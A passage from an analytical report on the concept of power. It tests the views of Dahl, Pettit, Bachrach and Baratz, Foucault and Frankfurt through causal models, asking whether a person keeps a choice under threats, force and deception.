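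Only the first column changes. The calculating Jones responds to the mechanism behind the sanction, as the agent test requires, but only if he knows about the change. Otherwise, he is indistinguishable from the habitual Jones.

A secret change to r therefore works as an object-level intervention on whether Jones fails, even if the teacher decides on it months before the holidays. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* points out that the two kinds of intervention differ in what the agents know when they decide, not in the order of events.

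Such a bluff could last a long time. The calculating Jones would have to defy a threat to discover that the teacher no longer fails anybody, and he does that only when the effort is above 99, or about one holiday in a hundred. Meanwhile, the bluff leaves him worse off by about 48 per holiday on average than if he knew that r was 0. The habitual Jones has just as few chances to find out, and might not change his behaviour if he did.

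M is the same for both Joneses at r = 1, and it leaves open whether either of them could still refuse.

### Silence, absence and what B would have done anyway

Pettit also corrects p₂. Dahl compares A's action with A's inaction, but Pettit thinks he should compare it with A's absence. The difference matters when A's silence also influences B.

Suppose students know that the teacher fails half of those who haven't read the book, without threatening anybody. Jones now reads if the effort is below 50, even when the teacher says nothing, so p₂ rises to 0.50. An explicit threat that the teacher always carries out still gives p₁ = 0.99, so M is only 0.49. If students know that the teacher fails every non-reader, the threat adds nothing and M is 0. By Dahl's measure, the teacher seems to lose power as students become more afraid of the consequences of not reading. Comparing the threatened Jones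 with a Jones whose teacher never fails anybody over the book instead gives a difference of 0.98 in each case.

In the graph, A's inaction is one value of the variable "threat", while A's absence is a change to the rules A follows. B has to know about that change. If the teacher left the college in secret, Jones would keep reading out of fear of the teacher.

Pettit's baseline has a drawback, because "A is absent" doesn't describe one definite alternative. If the teacher left, the college might hire somebody kinder, hire somebody stricter or cancel the course, and each would give a different p₂. Dahl's baseline is easier to specify, but I think Pettit's is better for a relationship in which B has learned what to expect, as long as the modeller states what replaces A. Switching to Pettit's baseline can raise M from 0 to 0.98, so it is hard to regard the switch as a minor correction.

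Pettit also holds that A can have power over B even if B would have done x anyway. Suppose the effort is 0.5. Jones reads the book with or without the threat, so M is 0 for that holiday. But if the effort had been 50, the same threat would have made him read. The 0.98 is the average of M over the possible efforts. If we know Jones's effort, M is 1 when it is between 1 and 99, and 0 otherwise.

We can represent the teacher's power over the keen Jones in two ways. One is to vary the effort and see how often the threat would have made the difference, which is 98% of the time. The other is to compare working for a result with working against it, as Dahl did for senators. If the teacher threatened to fail Jones for reading the book, even the keen Jones would leave it alone, so M\* is 1 − 0 = 1. This second method assumes that the teacher could make the opposite threat. A teacher with the authority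 to assign books but not to forbid them can't, so varying the effort is usually safer.

Pettit further extends Dahl's analysis beyond one-off actions with one-off effects, to cover such cases as A watching over B's choice without stepping in.

### How critics have read Dahl

Dahl's critics mostly had a different work in mind, *Who Governs?* (1961), which studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven and counted the people who successfully initiated proposals as the most influential. Bachrach and Baratz objected in 1962 that power can also mean keeping an issue off the agenda. In 1974, Steven Lukes added that it can mean shaping what people want. Dahl became known for having seen only the first of what came to be called the three "faces" of power.

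The political scientist David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that this story confuses a concept with a way of measuring it. Bachrach and Baratz never cite the 1957 article, and they discuss only one of the six measures of influence in Dahl's book. According to Baldwin, Lukes later conceded that the 1957 concept covers all three faces, but thought it too broad to have guided the New Haven research. In an earlier article, *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015), Baldwin argues that the concept implies nothing about B's preferences, doesn't require compulsion, and allows for indirect and long-term influence.

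The formula supports Baldwin here because w can be any action. Suppose the teacher, instead of threatening Jones, spends the term persuading him that the book is worth 50 rather than 1. Jones then reads it if the effort is below 50, so M is 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. A threat that the teacher carries out half the time has the same M.

Jones's average payoff is 12.5 if the teacher persuades him (judged by his new view of the book) and −36.5 if the teacher threatens him. M doesn't reflect this difference, and Dahl thought a definition of power shouldn't. Baldwin quotes Dahl's argument that if we define power and interests separately, we can still say everything we want to about how they are related. Lukes originally required that power harm B's interests, but dropped the requirement in 2005, citing seat belts, teaching and parenting.

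Threat and persuasion do differ in the mechanised graph. The threat depends on the mechanism for failing, while persuasion changes how Jones's payoff depends on reading. If Jones learns that the teacher will never fail anyone, M falls to 0 for the threat but stays at 0.49 for persuasion.

Baldwin is less convincing on intention. Lukes complained that Dahl's concept includes accidental influence. Baldwin replies that the important word in Dahl's definition is "get", because getting somebody to do something implies a purpose, as when a parent tells a son to get a haircut. That may be true of the definition's wording, but Dahl explicitly says that M is independent of A's intent, and his example of the boy who goes swimming depends on this.

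If we want to count only intended influence, we can test A as well as B. Kenton and colleagues suggest that adaptation can distinguish the influence a system is trying to have from incidental influence. Suppose the father learns that his requests send the boy swimming. If he was asking in order to get the lawn mowed, he should stop asking or ask differently. If he carries on as before, he may have had some other reason to ask.

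A more serious limitation of M is that it ignores costs. If the penalty for failing were 99 instead of 98, a threat the teacher always carried out would make Jones read at every level of effort, and M would be 0.99. If the penalty were 10,000, M would still be 0.99, although refusing would be ruinous. In response to proposals to measure power by changes in B's behaviour, the economist John Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, brought in opportunity costs, meaning what people give up by acting as they do. Baldwin notes that Dahl welcomed this as a highly important addition, and regrets that later debates about power largely neglected it. With a model of B's decision, such a cost is easy to report alongside M. For the threatened Jones, the expected penalty for refusing is 98r.

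### Which intervention to use

To find out what a particular threat did on one occasion, we need an object-level intervention on the threat, which leaves Jones's decision rule unchanged. This intervention is the closest match to Dahl's formula.

M may differ if Jones knows that somebody has intervened. Suppose the teacher always carries out threats made by choice, but only half of those the dean orders. If the dean secretly orders a threat, Jones takes it for an ordinary one and M is 0.98. If the dean announces that every teacher must threaten every student, Jones expects the teacher to follow through only half the time, and M is 0.49. M measures the effect of one threat under the existing rules in the first case, and the effect of a new rule about making threats in the second.

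Even the object-level version depends on which rules people have adopted. In the job market example from *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, A is the worker, B is the firm, w is getting a degree and x is hiring the worker.

- In the equilibrium already described, the firm hires only graduates, so M is 1.
- In another, some of the hard-working people go. The firm hires every graduate and 80% of the others, so M is 0.2.
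- In a third, nobody goes, and the firm would turn away a graduate if one ever applied, so M is −1.

The payoffs and the mix of workers are the same in all three, so a figure for M is incomplete without the policies that A and B are following. Where we don't know those policies, we should report the whole range.

Other versions of Dahl's idea need a mechanism intervention. In 1976, in a change Baldwin regards as fundamental, Dahl defined influence in terms of A's preferences leading to a change in B's behaviour. He did this partly to account for "anticipated reactions", in which B acts on what B expects A to want. For example, a student might read every book his teacher is known to admire. The teacher may never mention the books to him, so there is no act to set to "done" or "not done". Instead, we have to change what the teacher prefers, let the student learn of it, and see whether he reads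 something else. Pettit's comparison with A's absence also needs a change that B knows about.

We can test a claim about what A's power rests on by removing that base and measuring the power again. Dahl said that his power over Jones rested on his right to fail Jones. To check this, we would have the college abolish that right and tell Jones. With the calculating Jones, M would fall from 0.98 to 0, and Dahl would be right. With the habitual Jones, M would stay at 0.98, so Dahl's power would have to rest on something else, such as Jones's habit of obeying teachers.

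## Power or force: whether the person keeps a choice

Suppose a bouncer wants a customer to leave a nightclub. He can threaten to call the police, or he can pick the customer up and carry him out. If the customer would otherwise have stayed, and both methods always work, Dahl's measure M is 1 for each. M compares what happens when the bouncer acts with what happens when he doesn't, and it doesn't depend on whether the customer could have refused.

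You can't tell from the size of M whether B has a choice. A bouncer who throws customers out by force, but loses his grip on one in ten, has an M of 0.9 over people who have no choice. A threat that nobody ever defies has an M of 1, even if everyone could have defied it.

Some theorists therefore add a choice condition, which requires that B can still comply or refuse when faced with what A does. An early version comes from the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who considered in *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology* what one person's absolute subordination to another would mean. The subordinate would contribute nothing of their own, and the relation would be like the one between a person and a lifeless object. Simmel thought this hardly ever occurs among people. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* explains that a subordinate can usually choose between submission and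 punishment, which may be little consolation but makes submission partly active. Simmel held that a relation must leave some choice of this kind to be social at all, and that relations could do so to different degrees.

### The sentry and the three intruders

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) includes choice in its definition of power. Bachrach and Baratz complained that studies of how towns make decisions used "power" and "influence" almost interchangeably and neglected force and authority. To separate these ideas, they imagined an armed sentry who orders three intruders, one after another, to halt or be shot.

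The first is an unarmed man in uniform. He stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, and he would have stopped even if the sentry had been unarmed. Bachrach and Baratz conclude that the sentry had authority but did not exercise power, because the threat made no difference. M depends on which of the sentry's acts we ask about. It is 1 for giving the order if the soldier would otherwise have kept walking, but 0 for pointing the gun while giving it.

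The second intruder, a saboteur, ignores the order and tries to smash through the gate, and the sentry shoots him dead. This is force, because the sentry has kept him out without getting him to comply. A causal graph can show the difference between power and force if it has separate variables for what the saboteur tries to do and whether he gets in. The order has an M of 0 over the attempt, and the shot has an M of 1 over his staying out. A researcher who recorded only whether intruders got in would credit the sentry with complete power over the saboteur.

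The third man wants to die but can't bring himself to take his own life. He ignores the order so that the sentry will shoot him, and the sentry does. Bachrach and Baratz think this man exercised power over the sentry. They anticipate the objection that he had no sanction to threaten, and answer that the sentry faced dishonour and prison if he didn't fire.

This verdict is much less convincing than the other two. The army would have imposed those penalties, and the sentry had no idea that the man wanted him to shoot. Bachrach and Baratz use the term manipulation, which they treat as an aspect of force, for cases where B does what A wants without realising that A is demanding it. By their own definitions, the man seems to have manipulated the sentry.

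### When a threat gives A power

According to Bachrach and Baratz, being able to punish B gives A power over B only if four things are true of B.

- B knows what A is demanding. The sentry has no power over an intruder who is deaf or doesn't understand English, at least when he shouts the order, because the intruder doesn't know what his alternatives are.
- B regards the threatened sanction as a loss. A president gains nothing by threatening to campaign against a congressman who thinks this would win him votes.
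- B minds that loss more than the cost of complying. Fear of injury didn't stop Black protesters in the American South from holding sit-ins, because they cared more about their cause.
- B believes that A would carry out the threat. Indians sat on railway tracks in defiance of the British, who they knew put human life above obedience.

The calculating Jones reads if e is below 1 + 98r, where e is the effort of complying, r is how likely he thinks the teacher is to fail him, and 98 is how much he minds failing. This rule combines the last three conditions. The first condition must hold before he can apply the rule, since he can't weigh a threat he hasn't heard.

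B must also comply out of fear of the sanction. The Jones who obeys teachers out of habit, whatever the penalty, doesn't meet this requirement. Bachrach and Baratz would presumably say that the teacher influenced him, because they use "influence" for compliance that comes neither from fear of sanctions nor from seeing reasons for the demand.

### Your money or your life

Bachrach and Baratz distinguish power from force by whether the person keeps a choice. If A demands B's money or his life and B hands over his wallet, A has exercised power. If A has to kill B to get the wallet, A has used force. Under power, they write, "it is B who chooses what to do", whereas under force A chooses, since B can no longer comply or refuse once the fist or bullet is on its way.

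Bachrach and Baratz disagreed with the sociologist Robert Bierstedt, who called "your money or your life" a symbol of naked force because it reduces B's alternatives to two. They think two alternatives are enough for B to have a choice. They compare their view with that of Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that his ship will sink does so "very willingly", since he may refuse. This is a minimal notion of choice, but their definition depends on it. If a choice had to include some acceptable way of refusing, the robber who gets the wallet by threatening B would be using force rather than power.

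Force can also turn into power from one moment to the next. Suppose A is beating B and pauses between blows to let him comply. Bachrach and Baratz say that if B gives in, he does so out of fear of the next blow, so A now has power over him.

In a mechanised graph, physical force acts like an object-level intervention. A bouncer who carries a customer out sets the customer's position directly, so the customer's decision rule no longer affects where he ends up. If the bouncer only threatens him, the customer's decision rule still determines whether he walks out.

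Manipulation is harder to classify. Bachrach and Baratz class it with force because they think a manipulated person has no choice about what to do. But suppose a dealer tells a buyer that a car has had one owner when it has had six. The buyer still decides whether to buy, and would have decided differently if the price had been much higher. But the buyer can't decide whether to go along with the deception, because the buyer doesn't know about it. So a deceived person can keep a choice between actions while losing the choice between complying with A and refusing, whereas the saboteur lost both when the sentry fired.

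### Foucault's free subjects

The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault reached a similar condition by a different argument. *The Subject and Power* (Foucault, 1982) distinguishes violence, which forces, bends or breaks a body, from power, which acts on what people do or might do. Power therefore needs somebody who can still respond in more than one way, so for Foucault, people have power "only over free subjects, and only insofar as they are free". He doesn't count the physical constraint of a slave in chains as a power relation.

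Foucault sets the standard for freedom very low. In an earlier lecture, *Omnes et Singulatim*, published in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he describes a man who has been chained up and beaten. This is force, but if his captors induce him to speak when he could have kept silent and died, they have exercised power over him. Bachrach and Baratz reach the same verdict about the man who gives in between blows. The example also suggests that the choice condition has to apply to a particular action, since the chained man can't choose to walk away but can still choose whether to talk.

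The two accounts otherwise have little in common. Bachrach and Baratz require a conflict of values and a threatened sanction. Foucault requires neither, and he counts inciting, seducing and making things easier as ways of exercising power. He also allows violence as an instrument of power, which is consistent with his account because violence against one person may influence the choices of everyone who hears about it.

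Foucault writes that power in the extreme "constrains or forbids absolutely", which is hard to reconcile with his condition that B must have several possible responses. Perhaps he means that people can disobey even an absolute prohibition. If he means that power can leave B with only one possible action, he has given up the distinction between power and constraint.

### Pettit's two kinds of control

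Pettit, who accepts Dahl's analysis of power with some corrections, uses choice to distinguish between kinds of control. When people deliberate, they assume of each option, "I can do that or not do that." A can control B in ways that respect this assumption, for example by giving B advice or offering a reward that B can refuse. A can also undermine it by blocking an option, attaching a burden to it, deceiving B, or standing ready to interfere if B chooses the wrong thing.

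Pettit classifies the robber's threat differently from Bachrach and Baratz. They stress that B can still choose between his wallet and his life, whereas Pettit groups the threat with the locked door and the lie because it burdens one of B's options. Bierstedt had similarly noticed that the robber takes away B's option of keeping both his wallet and his life, even though B can still choose between them.

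The table compares the two classifications. In the first five rows, we assume that B would otherwise have acted differently, so M is above 0.

| What A does | Bachrach and Baratz | Pettit |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice, which B follows | Influence, or authority if B sees the reasons for it | Control that respects B's choice |
| Offers a refusable reward, which B accepts | Unclear | Control that respects B's choice |
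| Threatens B, who gives in | Power | Control that undermines B's choice |
| Locks B in a room | Force | Control that undermines B's choice |
| Deceives B into doing something | Manipulation, an aspect of force | Control that undermines B's choice |
| Secretly stands ready to stop B, but never needs to | Not power, since A has made no threat | Control that undermines B's choice |

The refusable reward is an unclear case because Bachrach and Baratz count promised rewards as sanctions, but their final definition mentions only B's fear of losing something. The main disagreement over the word "power" is about the locked room and the deception, which Pettit counts as power and Bachrach and Baratz call force. Pettit can still say that A has left B less free without denying that A has power over B.

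### The case against the condition

Bierstedt described force as power made manifest, and others have also treated it as a kind of power. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes Max Weber's definition of power, a favourite among sociologists, as people's chance of realising their own will "even against the resistance of others". The sentry does this when he shoots the saboteur. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, quoted in the conflict-resolution website CRInfo (2003), called violence "the ultimate kind of power". Dennis Wrong's *Power* has a chapter on force and manipulation as two forms of power.

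Lukes points out in *Power: A Radical View* that Bachrach and Baratz use "power" in two senses in their 1970 book. One is the narrow definition, compliance through the threat of sanctions, which Lukes suggests calling "coercion" to avoid confusion. The other covers all forms of successful control, including force and manipulation.

Dahl avoided the issue by asking his readers to let him use "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably. He accepted that distinctions between them were necessary for many purposes, but he wanted to define the basic notion that seemed to lie behind them all. Adding a choice condition would have defeated that purpose.

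A more general reason to leave choice out of the definition of power comes from the sociologist Marion Levy, who warned against putting the most important features of something into its definition, because they then become true by definition. Baldwin quotes this warning to defend Dahl's decision to define power without mentioning interests, but it also applies to choice. If "power" partly means that B can refuse, then Foucault's statement in the Tanner Lectures that there is no power without potential refusal is true by definition, even though it sounds like a discovery about prisons and governments. No prison could disprove it, because if nobody there could refuse anything, we would have to say that the guards were using force.

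Bachrach and Baratz defend the distinction between power and force by showing that using force can change how much power A has afterwards. They regard carrying out a threat as an admission of defeat, because the threat has failed to secure compliance. For example, President Truman dismissed General MacArthur in 1951 after failing to make the general go along with his Korea policy. But punishing one person can make others take the next threat more seriously. Suppose students think there is a 50% chance that their teacher will carry out a threat to fail them. In the earlier model of Jones, this gives an M of 0.49. If the teacher then fails one student and the others raise their estimate to 80%, M rises to 0.78.

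Force can also reduce A's power. Bachrach and Baratz describe a child who loses a prized toy as a punishment and finds the loss bearable. If students similarly discovered that their loss from failing was only 40 instead of 98, M would fall to 0.40, even if they were certain the teacher would carry out the threat. The Nazis' killing of hostages in occupied countries stiffened resistance by making more people value freedom above their own lives.

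These examples are a good reason to have separate words for threatening people and carrying out the threat. But force could still be a kind of power, since we could describe the same effects by saying that one kind of power had strengthened or weakened another.

### What the choice of definition changes

The definition of power can determine what a study finds. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a town in the American South where white residents comply with a federal court's order to desegregate. Local officials fear prosecution for contempt, and businessmen fear a boycott. Moderates accept the ruling, or at least the court's right to make it. Some residents disagree with it but follow people they respect, and a large group conforms while hardly aware of it. If none of these people would have complied without the order, M is 1 for all of them, but by the 1963 definition the court exercised power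 only over the officials and the businessmen.

The narrower definition also requires more evidence, because the researcher has to know why people complied. Bachrach and Baratz expected critics to object that this takes mind-reading. They replied that social scientists can infer intent from behaviour, as courts do, but conceded that their approach was less workable than Dahl's.

They give the example of an ambitious young man who unhappily obeys his rich uncle. This is influence if he obeys because he admires wealthy men, and power if he obeys because he hopes to inherit. He may not know which it is. A mechanism intervention could give better evidence than asking him. For example, the uncle could irrevocably leave all his money to charity and tell his nephew. If the nephew was obeying only for the inheritance, he would no longer have a reason to, but any admiration might remain.

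To measure A's power, it seems best to report M separately from whether B had a choice. The bouncer has an M of 1 whether he threatens the customer or carries him out, and we can add that the customer could have refused only in the first case. Readers can then count both cases as power, or only the first if they don't think force is a kind of power. But this only works if we can find out whether B could have refused.

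## Whether passing the test shows that the person could have chosen otherwise

Suppose A does something, w, and B then does x. "B might have done otherwise" can mean at least three things:

- Dahl's claim is that B would not have done x if A had not done w.
- The claim behind the agent test is that B would have followed a different rule if B's actions had had other consequences and B had known it.
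- The choice condition is that B could have refused to do x even with A doing w.

Four cases show that none of the three claims implies either of the others, though it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Case | Would B have done otherwise without A's act? | Would B's rule change with the consequences? | Could B have refused, given A's act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taps B's knee and the leg kicks | Yes | No | No |
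| A chains B to a wall and B stays in the room | Yes | Yes | No |
| A threatens B over a book that B was going to read anyway | No | Yes | Yes |
| A asks B for a promise, which B then keeps whatever it costs | Yes | No | Yes |

The case of the chained person matters most for theories of power. Someone who wants to know whether A has power over B or merely uses force would be wrong to conclude that B had a choice just because B passes the agent test.

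### Every setting, or only the actual one

To find a terminal edge into B's rule, the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues goes through every available setting of the other mechanisms. One setting at which B responds is enough. If u and u′ are two settings of the mechanism behind something B cares about (as when most of the cheese moves from right to left), B's rule has to satisfy

P(B̃ | do(m, u)) ≠ P(B̃ | do(m, u′)) for some setting m of the other mechanisms.

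B must also stop responding once B's action has no effect. Let m\* be the setting B actually faces. The choice condition concerns only m\*, but the formula does not require m to be m\*, so B can pass even if B's rule never changes at m\*.

The chained person, B, passes the test because the experimenter can remove the chain. When B knows the chain is gone, B heads for the door if there is something worth having outside and stays if there isn't. With the chain on, B remains in the room whatever B tries, because the chain, like the conveyor belt in the mouse example, stops B's attempts from affecting the result. A prisoner who has given up trying therefore behaves as the test requires of an agent in that position.

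A decision rule also covers every situation B might face, so it can change in a part that A has made irrelevant. Suppose A hypnotises B into signing a contract. If the fee B receives for signing drops, B's rule may change from signing to refusing when not hypnotised, but B will still sign under hypnosis. The rule as a whole has changed, so B passes the test.

Kenton and colleagues have good reasons for making their test this broad. In their example of an agent whose actions a human can override, one node represents the agent's decision and another represents the action that takes place. The algorithm labels the agent's node a decision, and would do so even if the human overrode it every time, because the experimenter also tries settings in which the human never steps in. That is the right label if we want to know what kind of system we have. They also say that their method reliably classifies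 humans as agents, since people usually adapt when they are suitably informed of a change. But if nearly everyone passes in nearly all circumstances, we can't learn much about a person's circumstances from a pass.

Philosophers of ability draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) contrasts a trained tennis player holding a racquet at the service line with an equally good player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, meaning that nothing prevents her from serving. The agent test seems to detect something like a general ability to decide. The chained person has that ability but lacks the specific ability to leave.

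An object can also keep its dispositions in conditions that block them. A crystal glass stuffed with packaging is still fragile, though it wouldn't break if struck. Some philosophers therefore treat abilities as dispositions, which would let the chained person keep the ability to leave. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Randolph Clarke objects that if something would stop me from acting, and its presence is not up to me, then it is not up to me whether I use my capacity. The choice condition concerns what is up to B in this sense.

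### Keeping a promise whatever follows

A failed test doesn't show that B had no choice, either. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) describes a man who always does what he has decided to do, whatever the consequences. Someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does what he has already decided to do, and he does it. Frankfurt thinks the threat took no alternatives away from him, because it wouldn't have deterred him if he had decided on something else.

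Suppose B, a person of this kind, has promised to meet a friend at the station at noon. An experimenter announces that the fare has tripled, that B's employer will dock a day's pay, and that the friend is in a bad mood. B's rule doesn't change, so B appears to fail the test, even though nothing prevents B from staying at home.

A defender of the test can reply that the modeller has left out what B cares about, and that the graph should include a variable for whether B keeps the promise. Kenton and colleagues warn that whether a variable counts as a decision depends on what else the graph contains. B will go to the bus stop if the friend moves the meeting there, and will stay at home if the friend releases B from the promise. So B's rule does respond to what going to the station achieves, and B passes the test.

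The reply seems right about this promise, but only because an experiment supports it. Without one, we could just as well say that a wind-up mouse values going right. The experiment is to release B from the promise, which distinguishes B from someone who walks to the station every day out of habit and would keep doing so.

A vow of silence is a harder case. Keeping the vow and saying nothing are the same event under two descriptions, so giving each its own variable breaks the modelling rule that no value of one variable may logically rule out a value of another. No change in how the world works could let B keep the vow by talking. If B made the vow to somebody who has since died, nobody can release B from it either. The experimenter may therefore find no change to which B responds, though B could speak at any moment. So a failed test is weak evidence that B lacks a choice unless we have a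 fairly complete list of what B might care about.

### A narrower test

A test for the choice condition must leave A's conduct unchanged. We built the test below for this report from the same parts as the agent test, and no theorem supports it. We hold fixed what A has done (w) and A's actual policy (ã), which includes what A would do if B refused. We also leave in place anything A has already set up, such as a chain or a dose of a drug. We then check two things about B.

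- The effect check: set B's decision to "comply" and then to "refuse", as object-level interventions, and see whether the probability of some outcome Y differs. In symbols, P(Y | do(B = comply), w, ã) ≠ P(Y | do(B = refuse), w, ã).
- The response check: change something B stands to gain or lose, other than through A, and tell B. See whether B's rule changes for the situation A has created.

If both answers are yes, B keeps a choice about Y. We have to fix A's policy as well as A's act because a robber's threat is little more than words, and refusing him is dangerous because of what he would do next.

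Consider the student whose teacher is certain to fail him if he doesn't read a book. In the earlier model he reads if the effort is below 99, so he reads when the effort is 40. If we set his decision to "refuse", the book stays unread. If a holiday job would pay him k for the hours he would have spent reading, his cut-off falls to 99 − k, and he refuses once the job pays more than 59. His rule has changed although the threat hasn't, so he passes both checks.

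The figure of 59 is worth reporting alongside the verdict, because a bare "yes" on the response check shows very little. For almost any threat, some sum would lead B to defy it. If the penalty for failing were 10,000 instead of 98, his cut-off would be 10,001, because reading the book is also worth 1 to him, and the job would have to pay more than 9,961 before he refused. A "yes" is enough for Bachrach and Baratz, but someone who thinks a real choice requires a tolerable way of refusing can set a limit on the sum.

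The table applies both checks to seven cases.

| Case | Does B's decision change the outcome? | Does B's rule still respond to other payoffs? | Does B keep a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student threatened with failing | Yes | Yes, for example to a holiday job | Yes |
| "Your money or your life" | Yes for whether B lives, no for who gets the wallet | Yes, unless B panics | About complying, but not about losing the wallet |
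| Bullet in flight | No | No, because no decision would help | No |
| Chained person | No for leaving, yes for talking | No for leaving, yes for talking | Only about talking |
| Person drugged or hypnotised into signing | Yes | No | No |
| Buyer deceived about a car | Yes | Yes to the price, no to the facts A hides | About buying, but not about going along with the lie |
| Person whom A would override only on refusal | No | Yes | No, though B acts for B's own reasons |

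All seven people pass the original agent test if the graph includes something they care about, because the experimenter can try settings in which A makes no threat, fires no shot and tells no lies.

The wallet example shows why we have to specify the outcome. If the robber will shoot B for refusing and take the wallet from the body, B's decision affects whether B lives but not who ends up with the wallet. Bachrach and Baratz called this power and Bierstedt called it force, and each was right about the outcome they had in mind.

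Whether a victim's rule still responds to other payoffs depends on the victim. Suppose handing over the wallet would tell the robber where B's children live. Some people would then refuse, and some would be too frightened to think of that. Frankfurt describes two men who have already decided to do what a threat demands. One is so upset by the threat that he forgets his decision and acts from terror alone. The other feels the force of the threat and would have given in to it, but in fact acts on his earlier decision.

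Dahl's measure M is 0 for both the terrified man and the third man, because each would have done the same thing without the threat, even though the threat alone moved the terrified man and did not move the third. The response check could distinguish them, because no ordinary reason for refusing affects the terrified man while his terror lasts, whereas the third man is still weighing his reasons. This fits Bachrach and Baratz's account quite well, since they consider a person under power rational in the sense of choosing compliance as the lesser of two evils.

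Deception is the most awkward case for the test. The buyer of the car would respond to a higher price and so passes both checks, as the threatened student does. But the buyer can't respond to the true number of owners as long as the dealer keeps lying about it. To treat deception as a loss of choice, we would have to list which facts B's rule can respond to while A's policy stays the same. That list would distinguish the two cases, because the student can respond to everything that matters to him, while the buyer can't respond to the fact the dealer is hiding.

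### Would B have refused if B had chosen to?

The effect check is close to an old definition of ability. G. E. Moore proposed early in the twentieth century that someone could have done a thing if they would have done it had they chosen to. In the graph, "had they chosen to" becomes an intervention on B's decision. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace this definition, known as the conditional analysis, from David Hume in 1748 through Moore to A. J. Ayer in 1954. It was popular with naturalistically minded philosophers until J. L. Austin and Keith Lehrer attacked it in the 1960s.

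In his counterexample, Lehrer imagines a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to these, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. The conditional is true, because he would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to take one because he can't bring himself to choose it. An intervention that sets B's decision to "refuse" likewise doesn't show that B could have reached that decision. This is why hypnosis passes the effect check and the narrower test also needs the response check. Lehrer's man fails the response check if he still can't eat a red one when we offer him ten pounds.

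Christopher Peacocke suggested repairing the conditional analysis by requiring that the person's trying be a fairly close possibility. The 2010 encyclopedia entry gives the counterexample of someone whose aversion is a passing mood. Trying is a close possibility, since the mood might easily have been different, but while it lasts the person is as helpless as the one in Lehrer's example. The response check avoids this problem if we carry it out during the mood. The check still doesn't settle what to say about a man who would eat a red sweet only to save a child's life. He responds to that reason, but it would be odd to infer that he could have taken one when little was at stake.

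Two other examples from that literature bear on the narrower test. In the first, a good golfer tries to hole an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, though surely she was able to. The effect check compares probabilities, not single results, so one miss doesn't make her fail. The second example comes from Anthony Kenny, who pointed out that he can pick a card that is either red or black but can't pick a red one on request. Suppose a jailer spreads a pack face down and promises to release B for drawing a red card. Which card B takes changes whether B goes free, so B passes the effect check. But if the jailer announced that black now wins, B wouldn't know which card to take instead. B can't adapt the rule for picking cards to the change, so B fails the response check.

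According to Mayr and Vetter (2023), in *Adaptive abilities*, accounts that descend from Moore's are also limited because they capture control over whether someone acts but not over how. For example, a speaker drops a section of a talk when time runs short, and a shopper turns right after seeing that the milk is on the right. Mayr and Vetter call this control adaptivity and consider it a core feature of abilities. Adaptivity resembles what the agent test is meant to detect, but Mayr and Vetter describe adjustments during one action, whereas Kenton and colleagues describe a change of rule.

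This distinction between whether and how applies to compliance too. The threatened student may have little say in whether he reads the book, yet he can skim it. Similarly, if A hypnotises B into going out for milk, B can't abandon the errand but may still find the milk if we move it. Finding it wouldn't show that B was deciding whether to go. The response check therefore has to use payoffs that bear on whether to comply at all, such as an appointment B will miss by going to the shop.

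### The watcher who never has to act

Many people think that we are morally responsible for what we do only if we could have done otherwise, a principle that Frankfurt set out to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) notes that everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" seem to rely on it.

In Frankfurt's main example, Black wants a man to do something but prefers not to reveal this. Black waits until the man is about to make up his mind, and intervenes only if the man is going to decide against Black's wishes. He would then use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the man's brain to make sure that the man decides and acts as Black wants. Black can tell in time because the man's face always twitches when he is about to choose one of the options and never when he is about to choose the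 other. The man decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that the man is fully responsible although he couldn't have done otherwise, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what he did.

Pettit's watcher, who stands ready to stop B and never needs to, is in much the same position as Black. The effect check gives the verdict Pettit would want, provided the graph has separate nodes for what the man is about to decide and what he ends up deciding, like the two nodes that Kenton and colleagues use for overridden actions. Setting the earlier node to "refuse" makes Black intervene, and the man complies anyway. Black acts before the man has decided, so if we drew a single node for the decision, Black's arrow would go into that node. Setting the node to "refuse" with the do operation would cut the arrow, and it would look as though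 the man could have refused.

It also matters that we hold Black's policy fixed and not just his act. Black has done nothing, so if we held only his act fixed, the man would be free to refuse. Theorists who say that B must keep a choice "faced with what A does" have to decide whether this includes what A is prepared to do. Fixing the policy seems better for studying power, because otherwise a watcher would leave B's choice untouched until he stepped in, and someone who feared the watcher could not describe what they had lost.

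One objection to Frankfurt is that the man still has an alternative, the twitch. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that on this view, cases like Black's only move the alternative to an earlier moment. Frankfurt responds that this "flicker" is at most a precursor of a decision, not the result of deliberation, and so has no moral significance. The flicker also has little significance for power, because a person who can only trigger the watcher cannot get a different outcome.

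Maria Alvarez raises a more basic objection in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*. She argues that Frankfurt's cases need a device that could cause an agent to perform an action the agent can't avoid, and that our concept of acting rules this out. If she is right, Black might make the man's hand move across the paper, but couldn't make him sign. Dahl's x would then have to be something like "the paper bears B's signature", which leaves open whether B acted. That description of the outcome is reasonable for the effect check anyway, because A usually wants the signature and doesn't mind how it gets there.

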